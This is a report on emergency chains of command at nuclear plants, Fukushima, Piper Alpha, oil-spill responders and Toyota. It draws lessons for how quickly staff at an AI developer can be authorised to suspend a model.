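Section 50.54(hh) requires each plant to have procedures for such a call. They must cover verifying that the warning is authentic, staying in continuous communication with whoever gave it, contacting people on site and responders outside, and limiting the damage from an impact. The rule doesn't specify how to verify the warning. One simple method is to call the operations center back, using the numbers the NRC publishes in its regulations.

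This partly answers the worry that a stranger could talk a junior employee into switching off an AI model. To deal with impostors, a plant prepares a way to check the caller and trains the people who will use it. It doesn't reserve every decision for the chief executive, who can be fooled too. But confirming who the caller is doesn't show that the warning is right. Anthropic's doubts on 12 June were about the evidence, so a callback number wouldn't have settled them.

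A verified caller still can't operate the reactor, because another paragraph of section 50.54, in an archived copy from the NRC, allows only licensed operators to handle the controls. The same section allows the Commission to suspend or revoke a licence. The government can therefore order a plant to stop, but a qualified person who knows how to stop it safely has to carry out the order.

### What drills test

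Appendix E requires plants to test their communications with the NRC and with neighbouring state and local governments every month. Every two years, each site holds a full exercise of its emergency plan. The scenarios must vary over an eight-year cycle and include an attack on the plant, an event that starts at or quickly reaches one of the two highest emergency levels, and an event with little or no release of radioactive material. The low-release scenario is included so that staff don't learn to expect a disaster every time.

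In slides on its planning standards, the NRC marks a few as the most significant for risk. They cover classification, notification, accident assessment, and protective measures for the public. The emergency director makes most of the decisions in these areas.

The NRC also scores each plant on the share of its classifications, notifications and protective recommendations over the previous two years that were both correct and on time. A plant keeps the best rating, green, if it scores at least 90%, which allows a realistic margin for error under a 15-minute deadline. Real emergencies are so rare that the score comes mostly from drills, and plants know roughly when most drills will happen. The score is therefore decent evidence that shift managers know the procedure, but rather weak evidence of how well they would handle a confusing set of alarms at 4 a.m.

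### What the 2025–2026 overhaul has changed

In May 2025, Executive Order 14300 required the NRC to carry out a "wholesale revision" of its regulations. Most of the changes that would affect emergency calls are still proposals. As late as 28 October 2026, *Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK'd* (gHale, 2026) described a rule on using government test data in licence applications as the first major change to reactor regulations completed under the order.

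On 1 July, the NRC proposed letting all reactors use a more flexible form of emergency planning, so far meant for small and novel reactors. According to Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*, the proposal would keep the basic requirement that a plant can protect the public in an emergency, but loosen some detailed rules, including those on alert and notification systems. The NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, was aiming to finalize it around the end of 2026 or early 2027. A separate proposal in June would replace many prescriptive security rules with what the NRC (2026) calls a performance-based framework.

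In September the NRC proposed another set of changes, including new requirements for reporting nonemergency events, the group with the four- and eight-hour deadlines (gHale, *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed*, 2026). The public had until 9 November to comment (Bureaucracy Times, *Federal Register Watch*, 2026).

NRC staff had wanted to cut these reports for some time. Furstenau (2024), in *Reporting Requirements for Nonemergency Events at Nuclear Power Plants*, asked the commissioners for permission to propose cutting them. NRC slides on that earlier plan list the report on lost emergency communications and the one triggered by a news release among those to eliminate. Plants would still have to call within four hours about shutdowns that the technical specifications require. Dropping reports that nobody acts on could make the remaining calls more useful. But the report on lost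 communications seems a poor one to drop, because the regulator would want to know about a dead line before it next had to use it.

One completed change is Part 53, a newer set of rules for new plants, written to suit many reactor types. Its version of the emergency exception, as given in the eCFR, lets either a senior operator or a "generally licensed reactor operator" approve a departure from the licence. At plants that use generally licensed operators, that authority will be held even lower in the organisation than it is now.

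The NRC has also approved cuts to its inspections of existing plants, reducing resources for safety inspections by about 38% and for security inspections by 50%, according to the law firm Morgan Lewis. In a letter of 18 September, published by the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026), senators questioned whether the NRC had adequately assessed the combined effect of its reforms, which by their count span 27 rulemakings and 71 guidance documents. Even if the 15-minute limits remain in force, the inspection cuts will give the NRC fewer chances to observe whether a shift can meet them.

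## Fukushima: headquarters and government in the chain of command

Japan's rules in 2011 also put someone at the plant in charge. At Fukushima Daiichi, owned by the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), that was the site superintendent, Masao Yoshida. According to TEPCO's investigation report (2012), the emergency plan let Yoshida decide on and carry out whatever was needed to stop an accident from spreading, while headquarters sent him people and equipment. Headquarters also had to confirm "important matters" over a video link, and the company seems to have decided case by case which matters were important.

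At 14:46 on 11 March 2011, an earthquake cut off the plant's outside power, and the tsunami that followed knocked out its emergency generators. Operators lost most of their instruments and, eventually, the means to cool three reactors. A parliamentary commission known as NAIIC (2012) and a government-appointed Investigation Committee later investigated the response. The committee's final report covers the events in Tokyo in a chapter called *Emergency Responses Required and Taken by Governments and Other Bodies*.

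### Where TEPCO's leaders were

TEPCO's president, Masataka Shimizu, was on a business trip in western Japan. The company reached him at around 15:00, but transport had stopped and he got only as far as the Nagoya area that day. He tried to get on a military helicopter leaving a nearby air base at about 23:30. The defence minister wanted the helicopters for earthquake relief, so Shimizu did not reach headquarters until about 9:00 the next morning, about 18 hours after the earthquake. The chairman, Tsunehisa Katsumata, was in China and took about 25 hours to get there.

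NAIIC called it "inconceivable" that neither man was present or accessible. Calling Shimizu inaccessible seems too harsh, because he stayed in touch by telephone and approved important decisions that way. NAIIC also found that the two men understood the company's emergency structure differently. Telephone contact with Shimizu wouldn't have fixed that difference, which NAIIC thought very likely slowed the response.

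The plan did provide alternates. The first, Sakae Muto, the vice president in charge of nuclear power, left for Fukushima at about 15:30, as company procedures required. He was supposed to join officials at the off-site centre, a government building five kilometres from the plant that was meant to coordinate the response. The centre had lost power and didn't open until the early hours of 12 March, so Muto spent the night helping at the plant and briefing nearby towns while he waited.

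That left Akio Komori, a managing director, as acting head of the nuclear response in Tokyo. He had the authority, but the prime minister's office, the regulator and others swamped him with calls. He also had to leave his post in the middle of the night to brief the industry minister, Banri Kaieda, in person. An AI company could easily repeat this mistake by naming one alternate to do everything. Someone who spends the afternoon on the phone with cabinet members, as Amodei did on 12 June 2026, has little time left to run the response.

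When Shimizu arrived, workers were about to set off to open the valves of Unit 1, the reactor in the worst condition. Katsumata arrived less than half an hour after the Unit 1 building exploded.

### Venting Unit 1

Venting means deliberately releasing steam, and some radioactive material with it, from a reactor's containment vessel before the pressure breaks the vessel. No one in Japan, including TEPCO, had ever done it. Critics later accused the company of stalling to avoid releasing radiation. TEPCO denied this and published its own chronology, to which its main report adds detail.

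| Time, 11–12 March | Event |
|---|---|
| 23:50 | The plant finds that containment pressure has reached 600 kilopascals, about six times atmospheric pressure |
| 0:06 | Yoshida orders preparations for venting |
| 1:00–1:30 | Shimizu approves by telephone |
| About 1:30 | The prime minister, the industry ministry and the regulator approve |
| 2:34 | Komori visits Kaieda to explain the plan |
| 3:00 | TEPCO announces the venting, with Kaieda present |
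| 7:11–8:04 | Prime Minister Naoto Kan visits the plant |
| 9:02 | TEPCO confirms that residents south of the plant have left |
| 9:04 | Workers set off for the valves, but high radiation keeps them from opening one of them |

Approvals account for at most 84 minutes of this, and the plant continued preparing while it waited for them. More than seven and a half hours passed after everyone had given permission. Staff had no procedure for venting without electricity, so they assembled one from plant drawings and operating manuals while control-room crews worked under emergency lights. NAIIC found that the documents outlining the venting procedure were incomplete or missing. After 9:04 the main obstacle was radiation, and the plant began setting up temporary air compressors to open the valve that workers could not open themselves.

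Workers set off two minutes after TEPCO confirmed that residents had evacuated, so they may well have been ready earlier. It was reasonable to wait until people were out of the way of a radioactive release, but the wait added hours of delay that neither the approvals nor the damage to the plant caused, and the published times don't show how many.

TEPCO had an obvious interest in showing that it hadn't hesitated. But if these times are roughly right, letting Yoshida vent Unit 1 without anyone's approval would probably have saved only a little time. Kan's visit took Yoshida out of the plant's emergency centre for about 20 minutes, also a small part of the delay.

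### The seawater order

The decision about seawater went differently, because here the people in Tokyo tried to stop something that was already working.

The plant had been pumping fresh water into Unit 1 since about 4:00 on 12 March, but the supply was limited. At around noon, Yoshida ordered preparations for switching to seawater, with Shimizu's approval. At 14:54 he gave the order to inject it. The explosion at 15:36 wrecked the hoses, so workers had to clear radioactive debris and lay new ones. Seawater began to flow at 19:04, and two minutes later TEPCO reported this to the regulator, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA).

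In the prime minister's office, seawater injection was still only a proposal. At a briefing that began at around 18:00, Kan had asked for assurances that it wouldn't cause recriticality, a restart of the nuclear chain reaction. Ichiro Takekuro, a senior TEPCO executive who was there to explain the plant, felt the company shouldn't go further until it had convinced Kan. At 19:25, TEPCO's people in the office told headquarters and the plant that Kan hadn't yet approved the injection. After talking to the plant, headquarters decided to suspend it, but Yoshida secretly kept the water running.

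In TEPCO's account, Kan raised a concern but never ordered a stop. Takekuro inferred that the company ought to wait, and headquarters turned that into an instruction. Headquarters did so because Kan was head of the government's response, the company would need his cooperation in the days ahead, and it expected the pause to be short. NAIIC blamed a mindset of "obedience to authority", in which TEPCO's managers guessed what the government wanted instead of telling it what the plant needed.

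An AI company could make the same mistake when one of its own lobbyists reports that officials are unhappy about a model. The duty officer should at least find out whether any official has asked for something and, if so, whether it is a request or an order.

Yoshida was probably right to continue, since a reactor in that state needs water too urgently to wait for a meeting. But defying the order in secret was a bad way to run an emergency, because people in Tokyo were now planning on the false belief that no water was going in. If recriticality had been a real danger, they couldn't have corrected a decision they didn't know about. Yoshida already had the authority on paper, but he needed a headquarters that would defend his decision to the prime minister, or a rule as clear as the American one that lets a senior operator in the control room approve even a departure from the licence.

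TEPCO later conceded much of this, writing that headquarters had confused the work on site by putting an outside party's opinion above the judgement of the person in charge there. This admission is easier to believe than the company's claims that it never delayed anything, because it goes against the company's own interest.

The Investigation Committee reports that Takekuro and a colleague sometimes phoned the plant with advice from discussions in the prime minister's office, such as which reactor should get water first. Usually Yoshida had already reached a similar conclusion, so the advice changed little. On several occasions it conflicted with what he and headquarters thought necessary, and they gave way. The committee lists the seawater for Unit 1, the lowering of pressure in Unit 2 and the use of fresh water in Unit 3.

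### Around the agreed channel

Under the agreed arrangement, information was to go from the plant through TEPCO's headquarters to NISA and its ministry, and from there to the prime minister. TEPCO had no plan to station anyone in the prime minister's office. Takekuro and three colleagues went there to give a briefing and were on their way back to headquarters when the office asked them to return. They then acted as liaison officers, but for the first day they struggled to get information. Mobile phones didn't work in the basement crisis centre, they learned little over a shared landline, and their main source of news was a television. The ministers and advisers there also learned of the explosion at Unit 1 from television.

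Officials then began to contact the plant directly. On 12 March, Kan telephoned the site superintendent and handed the phone to an acquaintance, who suggested a way to cool the reactors based on Three Mile Island. The superintendents of both Fukushima plants explained that it wouldn't work in their conditions. According to TEPCO, this took several dozen minutes. The next morning, a direct line to the plant opened at the request of Kan's office, and Yoshida said that the prime minister and his staff used it frequently. Some of their questions were basic, and others were about evacuation zones, which were the government's own responsibility.

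The demand for approval spread to press releases. TEPCO's Fukushima office had shown a photograph of the exploded building without telling Kan's office, which reprimanded Shimizu on 13 March. Shimizu then told his staff to release nothing to the press without permission from Kan's office. The following morning, pressure rose in Unit 3, and Fukushima Prefecture wanted TEPCO to make this public before a 9:00 meeting, but the company couldn't get consent in time.

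### The case for the prime minister

Kan and his ministers had good reason to think that nobody was telling them anything. The head of NISA didn't know where the plant's emergency generators were when Kan asked him. The TEPCO team that came to help had no detailed information either. Live data from the reactors should have reached the government automatically, but the link failed within a minute or so of the earthquake. Nobody had connected its backup battery, because the cable was too short and the staff who were supposed to buy a longer one forgot.

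NAIIC, the harshest critic of Kan's intervention, accepted part of this argument. It found that the prime minister's office stepped in partly because the government's own system had broken down. It also thought that TEPCO's headquarters might have prevented the distrust, and the confusion in the chain of command that followed, by explaining from the start what was happening and how serious it was.

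But TEPCO was telling the government a good deal. By its own count, it had sent 82 formal notifications by 15 March and answered about 224 questions from NISA. Several TEPCO staff were stationed at NISA's emergency centre, with mobile calls to headquarters permanently open. The counts don't show how useful the answers were, but they suggest that much of the information reached NISA and went no further. The government also gave up its own source of information at the plant when its safety inspectors left on the morning of 12 March. Apart from a visit of about a day, they stayed away until 22 March.

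So Kan's office needed another source of information and could reasonably demand one from TEPCO, such as a few people with working telephones. On 13 March, TEPCO sent three liaison staff to the office with fax machines and computers, and the Investigation Committee found that communication improved. Officials could get information this way without calling the plant manager or weighing in on how he cooled the plant. NAIIC concluded that they should have left decisions about venting and seawater injection to TEPCO.

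Some decisions did belong to Kan, and those were slow too. TEPCO notified NISA at 16:45 on 11 March that the accident met the legal conditions for a nuclear emergency, which only the prime minister could declare. Kaieda brought Kan the request about an hour later. Kan asked technical and legal questions that the officials couldn't answer, and the discussion broke off while he attended a meeting of party leaders. He declared the emergency at 19:03.

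The law also let Kan delegate some of his powers to the government's local headquarters at the off-site centre. The annual drill had always included this step, and NISA drafted the announcement that evening, but nobody asked Kan to approve it. The local headquarters kept asking NISA whether it had the authority and got no clear answer. Eventually it assumed that it did and began making decisions about evacuation.

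### The withdrawal call

By the night of 14 March, Shimizu was back in Tokyo and could speak to ministers himself. Unit 2 was getting worse, and Yoshida wanted to send away everyone he didn't need to control the reactors. Shimizu telephoned Kaieda, the chief cabinet secretary Yukio Edano, and the head of NISA to say that the company might have to evacuate staff. He didn't say clearly that essential workers would remain. The head of NISA understood that some people would leave, but Kaieda and Edano thought TEPCO was abandoning the plant.

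Kan summoned Shimizu at around 4:00, and Shimizu denied planning to pull everyone out. Kan then went to TEPCO's headquarters, told the staff that evacuation was not an option, and set up a joint headquarters there with himself in charge. There is only weak evidence that Kan kept the workers at Fukushima, though some people have since called this his greatest achievement. TEPCO's written evacuation procedure excluded the emergency workers, and the company last saved it at 3:13, before Kan sent for Shimizu. The Investigation Committee could not confirm that TEPCO had considered a full withdrawal, and it never fully established what Shimizu had said on the phone.

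Here the chief executive was reachable, had the authority and spoke directly to the right ministers, but the message still didn't get across clearly. A two-line written note saying who would stay would probably have prevented the confusion that night.

### What Japan changed

In September 2012 Japan abolished NISA and replaced it with a more independent body, the Nuclear Regulation Authority. The prime minister still heads the response to a nuclear emergency and can give instructions to a plant's operator, but under the amended law those instructions can't override the new regulator's technical judgements about plant safety. This deals with part of the seawater problem, but a company could still treat a prime minister's question as an instruction.

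In a later report, TEPCO took up the Incident Command System, a method American firefighters developed. Each person in it takes orders from only one superior, so the system would not allow for a call from a politician to the site manager.

The government's side may have changed less. In his foreword to the Asia Pacific Initiative's *10-year Investigation Commission on the Fukushima Nuclear Accident* (2022), Yoichi Funabashi wrote that the prime minister's office still had no effective command structure when COVID-19 arrived.

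## Offshore oil: Piper Alpha and the qualified individual

During the 1988 fire on Piper Alpha, a North Sea oil platform, the managers of two connected platforms kept pumping oil while they waited for someone to tell them to stop. This was nearly the opposite of what went wrong at Fukushima, where people in Tokyo tried to overrule a site manager who was already doing the right thing.

### Two platforms that kept pumping

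Occidental Petroleum operated the Piper Alpha oil platform, about 120 miles north-east of Aberdeen. At about 22:00 on 6 July 1988, leaking condensate (a liquid that is mostly propane) exploded. The disaster killed 165 of the 226 people on board and two rescuers. A public inquiry led by the Scottish judge Lord Cullen concluded that the night shift had probably restarted a pump without knowing that the day shift had removed its safety valve.

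Piper was the hub of a pipeline network. Its oil joined oil from two neighbouring platforms, Claymore and Tartan, at a Y-shaped junction and flowed on to a terminal in Orkney. Gas pipelines connected Piper to both neighbours and to a compression platform called MCP-01. In *"Background" to the Piper Alpha Tragedy*, Sylvester-Evans (1990), who had worked on the investigation for the Crown, put the contents of the main oil line at about 70,000 tonnes and those of the three gas lines at nearly 2,000 tonnes in total.

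The times below come from Macleod and Richardson, in *Piper Alpha*, and are approximate.

| Time | On Piper | On Claymore and Tartan |
|---|---|---|
| 22:00 | First explosion, followed by an oil fire; the radio room is out of action | Both keep producing oil |
| 22:20 | The gas line from Tartan bursts | Both keep producing oil |
| 22:40 | | Tartan begins to shut down oil production |
| 22:50 | The gas line to MCP-01 bursts | |
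| 23:00 | | Claymore begins to shut down oil production |
| 23:20 | The gas line to Claymore bursts | |

An emergency valve on Piper's oil export line seems not to have closed tightly, so oil from the other two platforms could flow back to Piper instead of on to Orkney. It spilled from a broken pipe onto the deck below and burned there, heating the gas lines until they burst.

### What the managers knew and could decide

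CCPS's *Piper Alpha Case History* (2005), an American chemical engineering body's summary of Cullen's report, describes managers who knew Piper was in trouble but not how serious the trouble was. They assumed they would be told to shut down if necessary, but Piper could no longer send that instruction because the explosion had cut its communications.

According to BTW Media's second-hand account of the inquiry, Claymore's manager knew that Piper had a major emergency. He kept producing while he checked pipeline pressures and waited for clearer authority or an instruction, even though his staff urged him to stop. The order to stop eventually came from Occidental's office in Aberdeen. People on Tartan, which Texaco operated, didn't at first realise that their oil could be feeding Piper's fire.

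On paper, these managers already had authority over their own platforms. Since 1971, British law had required a registered offshore installation manager to be in charge of each one. The law followed the 1965 collapse of the Sea Gem drilling rig, which killed 13 people. The inquiry called for an "unquestioned authority" on every rig.

So Claymore's manager seems to have had the legal power to stop production, but no clear rule for using it when the emergency was on another platform. CCPS notes that managers had no training for that situation and that different companies owned or operated the platforms. The split between companies explains Tartan's delay better than Claymore's, since Occidental ran both Claymore and Piper.

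A simple default could have settled the matter. If a connected platform was on fire and had lost its command, the others would stop sending oil into the shared network unless something else was clearly safer. BTW Media proposes a rule much like this. It works even if the radio fails, because silence from the burning platform becomes a reason to act. A needless stop would have lost some production, but the platforms could have restarted once someone found out what was happening.

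Cloud companies that resell an AI model could face a similar decision. If intruders had taken over a developer's systems and nobody there was answering, a reseller would need to know whether it could cut off access without the developer's request. That question didn't come up in June 2026, when Anthropic was able to ask AWS to cut off access.

### What the delay contributed

The evidence doesn't show that the two managers could have saved Piper by shutting down at once. Shutting down the gas earlier would almost certainly have made no difference, because the pipelines already held so much gas that the other platforms couldn't have released enough of it in time.

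Macleod and Richardson think that shutting the oil lines between the platforms would probably have helped, because the burning oil broke the gas lines. But they also write that Piper was doomed once the first gas line burst, 20 minutes after the explosion. To prevent the burst, the managers would have had to shut the oil lines within minutes, with very little information.

According to BTW Media, Cullen found that Claymore should have shut down once the scale of that first gas rupture was clear, if not before. By then it was probably too late to save the platform, though a weaker fire might still have given the people on board more time. Cullen didn't find that an earlier shutdown would certainly have prevented the later ruptures. Sylvester-Evans, writing before the inquiry reported, treated the backflow of oil only as a possibility. The delay probably made the fire worse, but nobody can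 say how many deaths it caused.

Those first 20 minutes are still a useful measure for anyone designing an approval process. If Claymore's manager had needed a 20-minute telephone call to get permission to stop production, the call alone would have used up all the time in which stopping could have saved Piper.

People on Piper were waiting for instructions too. Many of the crew went to the accommodation block, as they had been trained to, and expected helicopters, but smoke had made the helicopter deck unusable within about a minute of the explosion. Piper's manager never ordered an evacuation, and 81 people died in the block. The survivors found their own way to the sea by climbing down ropes or jumping. Sending people to a refuge was a sensible plan for most fires, but it depended on someone being able to tell them when the refuge was no longer safe.

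Piper had held no full-scale shutdown drill in the previous three years. Cullen later recommended that companies choose installation managers partly for their ability to command, and that managers regularly practise making emergency decisions. Such practice might have helped the manager on Claymore, who had a title and a working control room but hesitated to act.

### Deepwater Horizon's two commanders

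Having two people in charge can cause the same hesitation. Deepwater Horizon, a floating drilling rig in the Gulf of Mexico, had both an installation manager and a ship's captain. The installation manager was in charge while the rig was connected to a well, and the captain took over when it was moving or in an emergency. On 20 April 2010 gas from the well exploded, and 11 people died. The US Coast Guard found that command did not pass to the captain immediately, and that he asked the installation manager for permission to use the emergency disconnect, a system meant to seal the well and release the rig from it. A crew member pressed the disconnect button about seven minutes after the first explosion. The system failed, probably because the explosion had already damaged its signal cables, so the delay may have made little difference. The disconnect would have had a better chance of working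 before the explosion, when drilling mud was already coming up onto the rig. The flaw in the arrangement was that command had to change hands at the start of an emergency, after two busy people had agreed that there was an emergency.

### A named person who can spend money

American law already had a remedy for unclear authority in oil spill cleanup. In March 1989 the tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground in Alaska and spilled about 11 million gallons of oil. The local response plan had promised equipment within five hours, but it arrived after about 14. Responsibility was divided among Exxon, the Coast Guard, the state and the pipeline consortium that responded first.

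Congress passed the Oil Pollution Act the following year. It requires owners of tankers and many oil facilities to have a response plan that names a "qualified individual" with full authority to carry out the cleanup. For tankers, a Coast Guard regulation (33 CFR 155.1026) requires the plan to name at least one alternate too, and one of these people must be available 24 hours a day. Each must speak fluent English, know the plan and be trained in the role. They must also be in the United States, with an exception for some Canadian ships near the border.

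The owner has to give each of them a document that states their full authority to do three things:

- activate the cleanup companies and other resources named in the plan, and enter into contracts with them;
- act as liaison with the federal on-scene coordinator, the official in charge of the government's response;
- commit the money that the response needs.

The authority to spend money is the most unusual of these. Many companies have an emergency contact who can wake up the right people, but a cleanup firm may not send boats until it knows who will pay. If the contact has to find a finance director at 2 a.m., the response will be slow even if someone answers the telephone immediately.

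Similar requirements apply to other ships and to sites on land. FindLaw's *Qualified individual and alternate qualified individual* shows that ships other than tankers must name people who meet the same standard. At shore facilities under Coast Guard rules, the person must also be able to arrive in a reasonable time, according to CustomsMobile's *Qualified individual and alternate qualified individual*. At facilities that the Environmental Protection Agency regulates, the person must have "full authority, including contracting authority", according to the agency's answer to *Under FRP, what is the definition of a qualified individual?*

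### From the first call

Suppose a foreign tanker hits a pier in a US port at 2 a.m. and the crew sees oil in the water. The captain tries to stop the leak, reports the spill to the National Response Center (the federal hotline for spills), and calls the 24-hour number in the ship's plan.

The qualified individual or an alternate answers. That person needs to know what is leaking, roughly how much, and whether anyone is hurt. They then activate the plan and call the cleanup company the owner has already hired. Under Coast Guard rules, the plan must provide for someone to notify the cleanup resources and authorise them to mobilise within 30 minutes of discovery, which here means by 2:30. The first group of equipment must be able to set off within two hours of that notice and, in the busiest ports, must arrive within 12 hours of discovery.

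The 30-minute clock starts when someone discovers the spill or a substantial threat of one. As at a nuclear plant, no confirmation is required, so nobody has to measure the oil first.

The cleanup of a large spill can last for months, and a management team takes over from the qualified individual. The Environmental Protection Agency's rules for facilities require the qualified individual to direct the cleanup "until properly relieved". A nuclear plant's emergency director likewise remains responsible until somebody formally takes over.

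### Under the federal on-scene coordinator

The government names its own decision-maker, the federal on-scene coordinator, in advance. The coordinator is a Coast Guard officer on the coast and usually an Environmental Protection Agency official inland. The qualified individual therefore knows which official has authority over a spill in a given place. Amodei, by contrast, had to deal with several officials at once on 12 June 2026.

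In an ordinary spill, the company runs and pays for the cleanup while the coordinator supervises. The coordinator, the state and the company usually try to agree on a plan through a joint command. But the coordinator can direct the response, issue orders to the company, or have the government take over the work and bill the company. A company that disobeys a cleanup order without good reason faces civil penalties and can lose the legal cap on its liability for the spill.

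The qualified individual's authority is therefore subordinate to the coordinator's. They can hire boats without asking, but they can't refuse to hire more if the coordinator orders it. This gives the company a strong reason to act early, since the government would spend the money anyway if the company did nothing.

Shipowners can tolerate delegating so much because they are already liable for cleanup costs. A qualified individual who hires boats at 2:30 a.m. is mostly spending money that the owner would owe anyway. But a developer that suspends an AI model over a false alarm loses revenue and annoys its customers for nothing, and no law would have made it bear those losses if its duty officer had waited. A developer therefore has a stronger financial reason than a shipowner to keep the decision with senior executives, so the case for delegation has to rest on the harm that a delay could cause.

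### Protection from liability

People who help with an oil spill can make it worse. They might put a barrier in the wrong place and let oil reach a beach that would otherwise have stayed clean. If the beach's owners could sue over that, cleanup firms might wait for written orders before doing anything.

For the qualified individual's liability, the Coast Guard regulation refers to a section of the Clean Water Act, 33 U.S.C. 1321(c)(4). Under that section, a person who gives care, assistance or advice in a spill isn't liable for cleanup costs or damages that result from that help, as long as it was consistent with the national response plan or directed by the federal government. The protection does not cover personal injury or death, gross negligence or wilful misconduct. It also excludes the responsible party, which for a tanker is normally its owner or operator.

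People whose beach is damaged can still claim compensation, because the responsible party must pay whatever the law excuses the responder from paying. The cost of an honest mistake therefore moves from the person who had to decide quickly to the company whose oil spilled. The regulation adds that qualified individuals aren't responsible for whether the owner's plan is adequate, or for contracting or spending beyond the authority in their document.

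Grid operators who cut off customers in an emergency also have legal protection, but an AI developer's duty officer has no obvious equivalent. The company could promise not to punish an employee for a reasonable suspension and to cover any legal costs. It can't take away other people's right to sue, though its contracts with customers can limit some claims. The oil rule's exceptions would be sensible limits on the company's promise, because an employee who suspends a model out of spite shouldn't have the same protection as one who misjudges a real warning.

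### Real authority or only a telephone?

The regulation lets a shipowner appoint an outside organisation as qualified individual if the organisation names the person and at least one alternate. Many owners do this. A foreign company may have no office in the United States, and even an American one might need several employees to cover every night and holiday, though calls are very rare. A specialist firm can spread the cost over hundreds of ships, and its staff will have seen more spills than almost any shipowner's own employees.

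An owner may hire a firm merely as a contact to satisfy the regulator, and expect it to ask before spending anything. The contractor also has a reason to check first because it wants the owner to renew the contract. Outsiders can't easily tell how often this happens. The regulation requires "full authority" but sets no minimum sum, and its reference to spending beyond the designation suggests that an owner can write limits into the document.

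The contractor still has real authority if the cleanup company will send its boats on the contractor's word alone. This is achievable for spills because the owner can sign the contracts and agree the prices beforehand. The contractor doesn't need to control the ship, only to buy help from other companies, which an outsider with a valid document can do almost as well as an employee.

This part of the arrangement would work badly at an AI company. An outside firm could answer the phone, verify the caller and hire investigators. But closing an account or suspending a model requires access to the developer's systems and someone who understands what doing so will break. Giving a contractor that access would create a new security risk. Without it, the contractor would have to persuade an engineer at the developer, who might well want to hear from a manager first. A small developer might sensibly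 share an answering service with others, but it would still need an employee on duty who was able and allowed to act on the message.

There is little direct evidence of how much the qualified individual has improved spill response. Tanker spills in American waters fell after 1990, but the same Act phased in double hulls, which prevent oil from escaping. The stronger argument for the role is that it removes one cause of delay, the search for someone who can sign a contract, though it doesn't help when a captain reports a leak late.

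## Toyota: recalls that only headquarters could order

In 2009, the president of Toyota's US sales company had no authority to order a recall. By contrast, the person an oil tanker's owner names as qualified individual can hire a cleanup company at any hour. Toyota's delays lasted months, so the company had plenty of time to reach its leaders.

The recalls concerned unintended acceleration, in which a car speeds up or fails to slow down without the driver meaning it to. Between July 2003 and April 2009, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, opened eight investigations into this problem in Toyota and Lexus cars. It closed most of them without finding a cause, according to the Toyota North American Quality Advisory Panel's *A Road Forward* (2011). Toyota had appointed this panel of outside experts, led by a former US transportation secretary,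 to review how it handled safety.

### Floor mats, sticky pedals and electronics

Toyota and NHTSA eventually identified two mechanical causes. A loose or badly fitting floor mat could trap the accelerator pedal, and some pedals grew sticky with wear and humidity.

NHTSA tested a 2007 Lexus and found that an unsecured rubber mat easily trapped the accelerator pedal. With the throttle stuck open, stopping the car took more than 150 pounds of force on the brake pedal, compared with the usual 30. Toyota recalled 55,000 mats in September 2007 but maintained that neither the mats nor the cars had a safety defect.

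In August 2009, a California highway patrolman, Mark Saylor, died with three members of his family when the accelerator stuck in a Lexus that a dealer had lent them. The car had a floor mat meant for a different model. In October, at NHTSA's urging, Toyota said it would recall 3.8 million vehicles, and in January 2010 it added another 1.1 million. On 21 January, it also recalled 2.3 million vehicles for sticky pedals. Many vehicles were in both recalls.

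Members of Congress suspected a third cause, the electronic system that controls the throttle. Their staff had found that about 70% of the sudden-acceleration complaints in Toyota's customer call records involved cars outside both recalls. But extensive testing by NASA and NHTSA, published in 2011, found no electronic or software fault that could have caused the acceleration. Insurance Journal (2011) reported that some safety advocates still disputed this in May of that year.

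Toyota's engineers therefore seem to have been right about the electronics. An American executive with full recall authority, under pressure from Congress to act, might have recalled millions of cars for a fault that didn't exist. The case against Toyota's way of making decisions rests on the two mechanical defects.

### Who could order a recall

On 23 February 2010, Jim Lentz, president of Toyota Motor Sales USA, testified under oath to a House subcommittee. The hearing transcript, *Response by Toyota and NHTSA to Incidents of Sudden Unintended Acceleration* (House Energy and Commerce Committee, 2010), records that Congressman John Dingell asked him whether he had been empowered to authorise US recalls. Lentz could make decisions about marketing, but he said he could not authorise recalls. Asked who was responsible, he answered, "Japan is responsible."

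Toyota's president, Akio Toyoda, gave the same account to another committee the next day. In his prepared statement (Toyota, 2010), he said that the Customer Quality Engineering Division in Japan had made every recall decision after checking whether there was a technical problem. He thought this process had lacked the customers' perspective.

Nobody else in America had the authority either. Toyota had separate North American companies for sales, for engineering and manufacturing, and for corporate affairs. Each reported directly to Japan, and no executive was in charge of all three. Toyota also made decisions by *nemawashi*, consulting everyone affected until they agreed. The panel thought this process caused significant delays in a crisis.

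NHTSA's acting head, Ron Medford, and two colleagues therefore went to Japan, where they met Toyota executives on 15 December 2009 to explain the company's duty under American law to find and report defects promptly. Transportation Secretary Ray LaHood told the subcommittee that his officials had already met Toyota's North American staff, but felt that the people in Japan were "a little bit safety deaf".

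The visit may well have helped. Lentz said that Toyota had made no decision about a sticky-pedal recall before then, and that he thought the visit probably influenced the decision, though he hadn't been in the meeting. In January, NHTSA's leaders also pressed the president of Toyota's North American company, and Toyota announced the recall two days later. LaHood argued that this informal pressure was faster than using the agency's legal powers. If NHTSA had opened a formal investigation and Toyota had resisted, he said, repairs would have started a year or more later.

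Some Toyota employees in the United States, not only those in Japan, saw an advantage in limiting recalls. In an internal presentation that Congress made public, Toyota's Washington office, which dealt with NHTSA directly, counted the limited mat recall of 2007 as a success that had saved the company more than $100 million. If its employees had had the authority to order a recall that year, they might have chosen the same small one.

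There was also a reasonable case for a central engineering team, because complaints were rare. In 2002, NHTSA received 29 complaints about speed control in that year's Camry, about 18 for every 100,000 cars insured for a full year. With so few reports, a company may have to pool data from all its markets to notice a pattern. But Toyota shared its pooled data poorly.

### Warnings that stayed in one region

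Lentz testified that most safety information had flowed one way, from the regional markets to Japan. In 2000, Toyota recalled a Lexus model in Britain because its floor mat could rotate and interfere with the accelerator. The panel thought Toyota could have responded faster to the later American complaints if details of this recall had reached North America.

Toyota sometimes had trouble recognising that two groups of customers were describing the same fault. Drivers in Japan complained that the 2007 Camry "knocked", and Toyota traced this to software for an engine sensor and fixed it in about August 2006. American drivers later complained that the car "hesitated". Toyota made the same change in the United States almost two years after the Japanese fix.

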